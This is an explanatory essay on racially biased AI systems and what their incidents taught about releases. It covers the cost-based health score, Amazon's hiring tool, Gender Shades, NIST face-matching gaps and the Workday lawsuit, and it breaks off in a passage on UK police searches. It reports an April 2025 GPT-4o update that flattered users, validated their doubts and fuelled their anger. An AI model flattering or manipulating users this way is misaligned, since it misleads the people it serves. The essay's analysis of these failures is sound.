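# Racist algorithms, toxic chatbots and what they taught about releasing AI systems

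## What counts as an AI incident and what releasing a system involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems label photographs, estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rank patients for extra care and answer questions in ordinary language. A training program, not a developer, derives most of these systems' rules from large numbers of examples. Since 2015, several of these systems have treated people differently by race or produced hateful speech. Companies withdrew some of them, altered others and defended a few.

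| Year | System | What came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google Photos, an app that labels pictures | It labelled a photograph of two Black people "gorillas" |
| 2016 | Tay, Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter | It posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages |
| 2016 | COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate reoffending | Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black people high-risk more often than white people |
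| 2018 | Face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | They got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men |
| 2019 | A risk score US hospitals used to select patients for extra care | Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score |
| 2021 | Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot | It made hateful remarks about minorities |
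| 2021 | Facebook's video recommendations | A prompt attached the label "primates" to a video of Black men |
| 2024 | The image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot | It depicted German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of colour |
| 2025 | Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform X | It praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages |
| August 2026 | Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results | It told users who said they were alone with people of certain origins or religions how to get to safety |

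### The definition of an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. This definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events. Its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that they record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true, so a disputed case such as COMPAS qualifies. They exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause, and an entry does not imply that the developer broke the law.

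A near harm is an event that something outside the system stopped in time. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Atherton and McGregor also separate incidents from issues, which are hazards that have not yet led to an event. The incident collection normally excludes errors that stay inside testing. For most of the cases in the table, the release is the boundary between a test result and a possible incident. A racist answer that a developer's own tester finds before launch is a test result, but the same answer given to a customer may be an incident.

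The AI Overviews case is borderline under the definition. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reproduced the warnings with searches naming Africans and Indians. The search researcher Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, got a warning for Muslims but not for Christians or Hindus, although other users reported similar answers for other religions. Accusations of racial bias spread widely in the French media, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error. If nobody called the police because of this advice, the case is an incident only if demeaning a group is a harm in itself.

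The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "hazard" for those that could plausibly do so. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss, which the database counts as an incident, would be a hazard under the OECD's definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

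McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls choosing "incident" over "accident" and "failure" because they leave out intended harm, and over "vulnerability" and "hazard" because they do not name events. A word that covers intended harm is useful for chatbots, since some users set out to make them offensive.

*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) sorted 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021 and found racial discrimination in 38 of them, about a quarter. Only bad performance was more common, with 48. These counts cannot give the true frequency of discrimination, because the database draws mainly on press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which analysed 962 incidents from the same database, warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

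### Two families of system

The systems in the table fall into two groups. The first scores or classifies people, and its typical harm is an unequal decision, such as a refused loan, a longer detention, or a place in a care programme that goes to somebody else. Researchers call this allocational harm, the unfair loss of opportunities or resources. The second group consists of chatbots and similar systems, such as image generators, and its typical harm comes from the text or images they produce. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines this representational harm as portraying someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. The paper treats it as both damaging in itself and a frequent source of unequal decisions later on.

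A system's family only loosely predicts the kind of harm it causes. Google Photos classified pictures, but nobody lost a job or a loan because of its "gorillas" label, and *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) places image tagging with the representational harms. A chatbot's words can also lead to unequal treatment if a user acts on them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does with words, such as demeaning a group, from the effect this has in the world. A developer can count demeaning outputs before launch, but the effect on how people regard the group is much harder to measure and mostly comes after release.

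The two families also differ in how developers build them. To build a score that helps a lender judge applicants, the developer gathers records of past borrowers' incomes and debts and whether they repaid. These records are the training data, the examples from which a model learns its behaviour. A training program searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts repayment. The resulting formula is the model, which may have a handful of adjustable numbers or millions. It returns a score for each new applicant. The lender picks a threshold above which applicants count as risky and decides how to treat those applicants. Later tuning means refitting the model on newer records or moving the threshold. The product is the whole system, including the loan officer who may overrule the score.

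A chatbot is built on a language model, a model trained to continue text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training one. Developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the training program runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its internal numbers when it makes mistakes. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including abuse. Developers then narrow its behaviour in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning, they reward answers that people prefer and penalise the rest.

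Two more layers lie outside the model. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, given before any user message. The output filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. The product adds an interface and often web search or a memory of earlier conversations. The *Safety Report* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that OpenAI built around several models, including GPT-5. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but a fault that comes from pre-training may take months to remove at its source, so companies under pressure tend to change the outer layers first.

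One organisation may also build a system that another operates. The developer is whoever built or supplied the technology, and the deployer is whoever uses it in a real setting. A software company developed COMPAS and the courts deployed it, while xAI both developed and deployed Grok.

### False positives and false negatives

A system that sorts people into two classes can make two kinds of error. Suppose a lender tests its scoring system on 100 past borrowers and already knows which of them repaid. The system should flag those who did not.

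| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not repay | 32 | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Repaid | 18 (false positives) | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 18 flagged people who repaid are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who repaid, which is 18 of 60, or 30 per cent. The 8 unflagged people who did not repay are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of everyone who did not repay, which is 8 of 40, or 20 per cent. The false positive rate differs from the share of flags that were wrong, which is 18 of the 50 flagged people, or 36 per cent. Much of the argument over COMPAS was about which of these measures to use.

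The lender can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. If it raises the threshold, the score might flag only 26 of those who did not repay and 9 of those who did, lowering the false positive rate to 15 per cent and raising the false negative rate to 35 per cent. The lender cannot determine by arithmetic which pair of rates is better. A false positive denies a reliable borrower a loan and a false negative loses the lender money, so choosing a threshold means deciding who bears the errors.

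The same terms apply to output filters. Blocking a harmless question about a religion is a false positive, and letting a slur through is a false negative. When developers tighten a filter after a scandal, they usually get fewer false negatives and more false positives.

### The steps of a release

A release makes an AI system, or a changed version of it, available to people outside the team that built it, so updating a live chatbot counts as a release. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of one such update, which shows all the steps of a release. In April 2025 the company changed GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The episode did not involve race, but the release steps are the same.

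The developer first decides what the system should predict or what counts as a good answer. For a score, this means choosing which outcome in the training data to predict. For a chatbot, it largely means choosing the signals that reward or penalise answers during tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

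Testing comes next. The developer of a score measures its errors on records left out of training. OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to the model, and checked its answers on dangerous subjects. For its most advanced models and for risky new features, it also used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. None of the launch tests measured flattery.

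Somebody then has to decide whether to release the system, and the decision depends on which tests can block a launch. OpenAI let its safety evaluations block a launch, but used its evaluations for false statements and deception more to track progress. In April, results on the fixed tests were good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it, and later called this the wrong decision.

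*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Wider access spreads power and lets more outsiders examine the system, but it gives the developer less control over misuse. The developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Developers can also widen access slowly or quickly. OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o throughout, but after the trial with a small group, it moved the update to general use in only two days, 24 and 25 April.

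A system keeps changing after release. By that spring OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each included new tuning and often combined many smaller adjustments into one model. Any change can make earlier test results unreliable. In April, each adjustment had looked beneficial when considered separately.

Monitoring and withdrawal are the last steps of a release. OpenAI watched early use and users' feedback for two days, rewrote the system prompt late on the Sunday to limit the damage, and on the Monday began a rollback, the return of a live system to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours. A chatbot's faults are visible because users post screenshots of them, but errors in a score can stay hidden for years. An applicant whom the lender refuses never gets the chance to show that the refusal was a mistake, so the deployer may never see a false positive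 unless it looks for them.

### When a lesson counts as applied

Companies keep repeating one another's mistakes in building and deploying these systems, as McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, which introduced the database. Facebook's "primates" label appeared six years after Google's "gorillas" label. So for every remedy, it is worth asking whether the developer announced the lesson, whether it had the remedy in place before a later release, and whether there is evidence that the remedy worked in that release.

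A company's statement is enough to show that it announced a remedy, and it shows what the company intends. Showing that the remedy was in place requires a record that the test, filter or rule existed before the launch date. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and limits, can provide that record. Outsiders often cannot find one, and the *Safety Report* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers safeguard and evaluate most advanced models. Showing that the remedy worked also requires evidence that the test found a fault the developer repaired before launch, or that the new version did better than the earlier one on the same measurement.

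OpenAI's account contains two of these findings. Experts did hands-on testing before the April update, and some sensed the problem, but the company launched anyway, so the existing check did not prevent the fault. In May, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery, but at that date it had only announced them.

A launch with few reported incidents is weak evidence that a remedy worked. McGregor, in his 2026 talk, compared AI incidents with road accidents, where a count of crashes is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. A chatbot whose audience grows tenfold may produce more incidents even as each conversation becomes safer, and the failures of a system with few users may go unreported, however serious they are.

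## Checking what the system is trained to predict

Developers start by choosing what a system should predict, but they can rarely train it to predict exactly what they care about. A hospital wants to know who needs extra care, an employer wants to know who would do a job well, and a court wants to know who will commit another crime. Databases don't hold these facts, so developers train the model to predict something that has been recorded, such as medical bills, past hiring decisions or, in the case of COMPAS, new arrests. This measurable substitute is called a proxy label.

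If past inequality shaped the label, the model will reproduce that inequality even if its data doesn't include race. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and has an operation, and the insurer pays $12,000. The other can't easily take time off work and misses appointments, and the insurer pays $8,000. A model trained to predict spending will give the first patient a higher score for the next year, and that prediction is probably right. But if Black patients are more often in the second patient's position, they will on average get lower scores than equally sick white patients.

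### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported this pattern in a commercial score that US health systems applied to millions of patients. The paper does not name the seller. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group (*Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*).

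The score helped to choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Its inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer had deliberately left race out. The system was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

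The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured. Outsiders seldom see more than a system's scores, but this team also had the inputs, the label and the patients' later health, so they could check the scores against both cost and illness.

Call the score R, the next year's cost C, and the number of active chronic conditions H. A score is calibrated for an outcome if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. For cost this was roughly true:

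E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. For illness it was false:

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the result does not depend only on counting diagnoses.

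Unequal spending explains how both findings can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Less was spent on their surgery and specialist care, and more on their emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and to patients' distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

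The researchers ran a simulation to see how the gap affected selection. They replaced a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures the size of the gap but does not predict what a better score would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses that nobody could have known about for certain when the patients got their scores.

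In a more realistic experiment, the team trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. None of the models used race as an input, and the team tested them on patients left out of training. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
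|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look respectable on ordinary measures of accuracy, yet the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

Care programmes exist partly to save money, which is one defence of the original score. The Society of Actuaries also used accuracy in predicting cost to compare ten widely used scores. But these programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they tend to increase spending on primary care, so even a buyer who cares only about the budget has reason to prefer the label in the middle row. Counting chronic conditions has a weakness too, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with poor access to care may go undiagnosed.

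The doctors did not correct the score either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random selection among patients with the same scores. The difference was not statistically significant.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They hoped to put the improvement into a future version, but the 2019 paper documents only its success on past records.

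### Amazon's recruiting model

The same mechanism also produced bias against women in a hiring tool. Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team at Amazon built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars, and its models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club.

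Dastin does not report exactly which outcome the model was trained to predict. It was most likely past hiring decisions, but scoring résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones would have had much the same effect. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Either way, the model was trained to predict how closely applicants resembled earlier candidates rather than how good they would be at the job, which was what Amazon wanted.

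Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's informants said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Such words are proxy inputs, meaning information that partly reveals a person's group. Developers can delete the proxy inputs they notice, but as long as a model is trained to favour people who resemble a mostly male group, it will give weight to whichever ones remain.

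Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, both because the tool was biased and because it recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### The check before launch

A developer can catch this kind of fault before release with a procedure in four steps.

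1. Name the real goal without reference to the available data. For the care programme, this might be "find the patients whose health would benefit most from extra nursing".
2. Compare the goal with the label, and ask what else moves the label. Spending also depends on access to care, arrests on where the police patrol, and job ratings on the opinions of supervisors.
3. Find a separate measure of the goal, and compare groups on it at equal scores.
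4. If one group is consistently worse off, change the label, retrain the model and repeat the comparison. If no available label passes, do not launch.

For hospitals, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* frames the second step as a question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Ordinary testing leaves out the comparison at equal scores. A team that checked only how well the hospital score predicted its own label, cost, would have passed it, even after checking Black and white patients separately, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

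The comparison requires a second outcome to measure and data on people's race, which many developers do not collect. The sample can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients (3 per cent of the available data) was enough to identify the least biased label.

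A model's inputs should be checked too. The checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. None of these is relevant to stroke, but they mark people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the care programme to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a score identifies. When the label is spending, an input that mainly records access to care can make the prediction more accurate but lead to a worse selection of patients.

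### Health scores since 2019

US hospitals are checking their predictive models for bias more often. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey for the US government. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 74 per cent had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and another 21 per cent did not know whether they had. The share that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 57 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of these hospitals using models to pick out high-risk outpatients for follow-up, the task of the 2019 score, rose by nine percentage points.

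These figures are hospitals' own reports, from a survey that about half of them answered, and they do not show which outcome the hospitals tested against. A check against recorded cost would count as a bias evaluation and still miss the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found. 80 per cent of the hospitals used models from the company that supplies their electronic records. These hospitals can test a score, but they probably have to ask the supplier to change the label. According to Healthcare Dive, a study in *Health Affairs* found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients.

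The largest public example still predicts spending. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, uses a formula to predict members' costs and pays private insurers more for members with higher predicted costs. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested a close approximation of that formula on 4.4 million people. For Black members it predicted $691 a year more than Medicare had spent on them, so the formula is generous when judged against recorded spending. But that spending reflects poorer access to care. The researchers therefore estimated what each group would have cost if its members had used care like white members of similar age and health in the same county. Reaching that level would take another $518 a year for each Black member.

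The researchers tried two corrections. One built the higher targets into the formula, and the other added a fixed sum afterwards. Both met the targets, and the formula's fit to individual spending, initially only 12.7 per cent, fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Cost is a more natural label here than in the care programme, since the formula exists to pay bills. The study could not test whether the extra money would buy more care for the people it is meant for, which depends on the insurers.

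### Screening job applicants

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to rank applicants, though the model may never have been trained to predict a hiring outcome. The employer sets the goal with an instruction such as "rank these candidates for this post", and the model's training determines what counts as suitable. Fine-tuning the model on the employer's own past hires brings back the problem Amazon had.

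One controlled test of such a model is to submit the same résumé twice, once with a name common among white people and once with a name common among Black people, and to repeat this across many résumés and jobs. Nothing else changes, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name. The test is inexpensive, and people outside the company can run it, but passing it is weak evidence that the label is sound. The hospital score took neither names nor race as inputs, so swapping names could not have changed it. The ratings from Amazon's models depended on colleges and verbs, which stay the same when only the name changes. An employer therefore also needs to compare how the groups fare among real applicants and check whether the ratings match later performance in the job.

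The dispute over applicant screening has gone furthest in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit that began in 2023. Workday sells recruiting software, and Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and was rejected every time. The plaintiffs rely largely on disparate impact, the theory that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others, even if nobody intended that. Political support for the theory has weakened. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the legal landscape as fractured after President Trump issued an executive order against the theory in April 2025.

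The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes two Workday tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Nothing in that description indicates that the tool is trained to predict past hiring decisions. The plaintiffs allege that the other tool, Workday Assessment Connector, learns only from an employer's existing staff and recommends fewer people from groups the employer disfavours, which would be the same mechanism as in the Amazon case. Workday told the court that the Connector merely links employers to other companies' AI features, and that Workday's software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. The judge let people over 40 join the age claim together because they share the question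 of whether the system disadvantages them, but she did not decide that question.

The court ruled twice more in 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the 6 March order changed little. In June, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the court let claims under California law proceed but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. A disability claim alleging that the tools infer illness from proxies such as employment gaps also survived.

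On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence for either side, because most job applications fail anyway. It matters in law that employers make the final decision, but this does not show that the ratings are harmless. The doctors in the hospital study also made the final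 decision, and their choices hardly changed the racial make-up of the programme.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The age claim depends on comparing equally qualified applicants of different ages, which nobody can do until someone matches applicants' ages to their ratings.

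## Measuring errors separately for each group

Even a system that predicts the right thing can make most of its mistakes on one group of people. A single error rate hides this because it is a weighted average:

overall error = (share of group 1 × error in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error in group 2) + …

Suppose one group makes up 90 per cent of a test set and has an error rate of 2 per cent, while a second group makes up the other 10 per cent and has an error rate of 32 per cent. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32, or 5 per cent. The developer can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy while the system fails almost a third of the smaller group. Developers who rely on the average can also choose the wrong repair. Halving the larger group's error rate to 1 per cent lowers the overall figure to 4.1 per cent but does nothing for the smaller group. Rare faults, such as the "gorillas"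 label in Google Photos, hardly change the average.

The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's errors separately for each group. Testers need to know which group each example belongs to, and they need enough examples from every group. In a test set of 1,000 people, the smaller group above has 100 members, and 32 errors among them would suggest a true error rate between about 23 and 42 per cent. If the group had only ten members and three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Testers therefore often have to collect extra examples from small groups.

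### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known evaluation of this kind, tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. Existing photo collections were too unbalanced for this test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women.

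The researchers built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and differed widely in skin tone. Three people labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the set and lighter-skinned men 30.3 per cent.

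In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each product got wrong.

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
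| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would get half the faces wrong, so an error rate of 34.7 per cent is very poor. The Face++ row shows why the researchers split the faces by skin type and sex together. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, and most of its errors were on darker-skinned women. Splitting by skin type alone gives error rates of 16.5 per cent for darker faces and 4.7 per cent for lighter ones, which would wrongly suggest a problem with dark skin in general.

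The overall error rate also depends on the make-up of the test set. On a test set with IJB-A's proportions of the four groups, the same group error rates would have given IBM an overall rate of about 5 per cent instead of 12.

Poor photographs were one possible explanation, since the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin tones. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent, against at most 1.6 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, and suggested that face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data might be responsible. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*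 (2021) cites experiments in which skin type alone had minimal effect on gender classification. The cause matters for correcting the errors, because adjusting the exposure of photographs will not help much if the training data lacks certain kinds of faces.

### What the companies did

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on new versions of the three products and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. All three named companies had released updates within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower, and their overall error rates 5.7 to 8.3 points lower. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent, compared with overall error rates of 8.7 and 6.6 per cent.

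This is good evidence that public criticism pushed the named companies to act, but it does not come from an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their products to that kind.

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had widened its training data and collected new photographs across skin tones, sexes and ages. IBM ran its own test, modelled on the audit, and released a new version of its service. Amazon disputed the findings. In January 2019 Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud business, objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches one face to another. He added that they had used an outdated version of the product, Rekognition,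 and ignored the high confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police. He wrote that Amazon's own test of matching had found no false matches at that threshold.

Amazon was right that a gender error rate does not measure how often a product will confuse two people. But Rekognition included the gender feature, and the auditors tested it as sold. Amazon's own test measured matching, so it did not address their result. Amazon could have addressed the complaint about versions by publishing the new version's gender errors for each group.

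In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely, and Microsoft ruled out sales to US police departments until the country had a national law regulating the technology. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. IBM and Microsoft had already reduced their errors before making these decisions, so accuracy cannot have been their only reason.

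### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter used a model to choose which part of a large photograph to show in a preview. The company had trained the model on records of where people look in pictures, and it cropped each preview around the spot the model scored highest. In September 2020, users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and the preview often showed the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested for bias before launch and found none, but agreed that the examples showed a need for more analysis.

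Twitter's researchers then paired photographs of people from different groups and counted how often the cropping tool kept each group's face. An unbiased tool would pick each group half the time. In May 2021 Twitter reported that the tool favoured white people over Black people and women over men. The differences were all under ten percentage points, much smaller than the gaps in *Gender Shades*. Twitter published the analysis and its code, and its mobile apps began showing ordinary photographs in full instead of cropping them automatically. The company could have retrained the model to shrink the gap, but its researchers concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Users also lost very little when the tool was removed. Police forces would later face a harder choice over facial recognition, because the settings with the smallest racial gaps also produced fewer leads.

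### Face matching in the NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face matching, the task that Amazon complained the auditors had left out. NIST takes algorithms submitted by developers from around the world and runs them on government photographs. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and counts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. In a 2019 study, NIST found that false positives often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negatives often differed by factors below 3. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on photographic quality, such as the underexposure of dark skin. False positives occur even in perfect portraits, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some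 groups, which can happen when its training data contained too few people from those groups.

Recent algorithms still show large gaps between groups. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) showed results for the algorithm innovatrics_011 on men aged 20 to 35. Its threshold was set for a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two different men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for two different men born in Ghana.

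Searching a database multiplies the risk. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Among 1,000 photographs of men from the searched man's own country, that chance would be about 4 per cent for the Polish man and 48 per cent for the Ghanaian. Some search algorithms work differently, so NIST also tests searches directly. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), searches produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for East European women, and 19 times as many for West African women. The database held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which explains a small part of the first gap. It held fewer West African women than East European women, so group size cannot explain the second gap.

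These results are for single algorithms, and some others have much more even error rates across groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* also objects to reading too much into the worst results, because NIST tests anything that developers submit and weak algorithms are less likely to reach customers. Still, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the differences had persisted in the latest results even as the leading algorithms changed.

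### Police searches in the UK

For years, British police have used a facial recognition algorithm with a large gap in error rates between groups. They compare pictures of unknown suspects, often from security cameras or phones, with about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, using software from the company Cognitec. The version in use dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had since updated the product several times.

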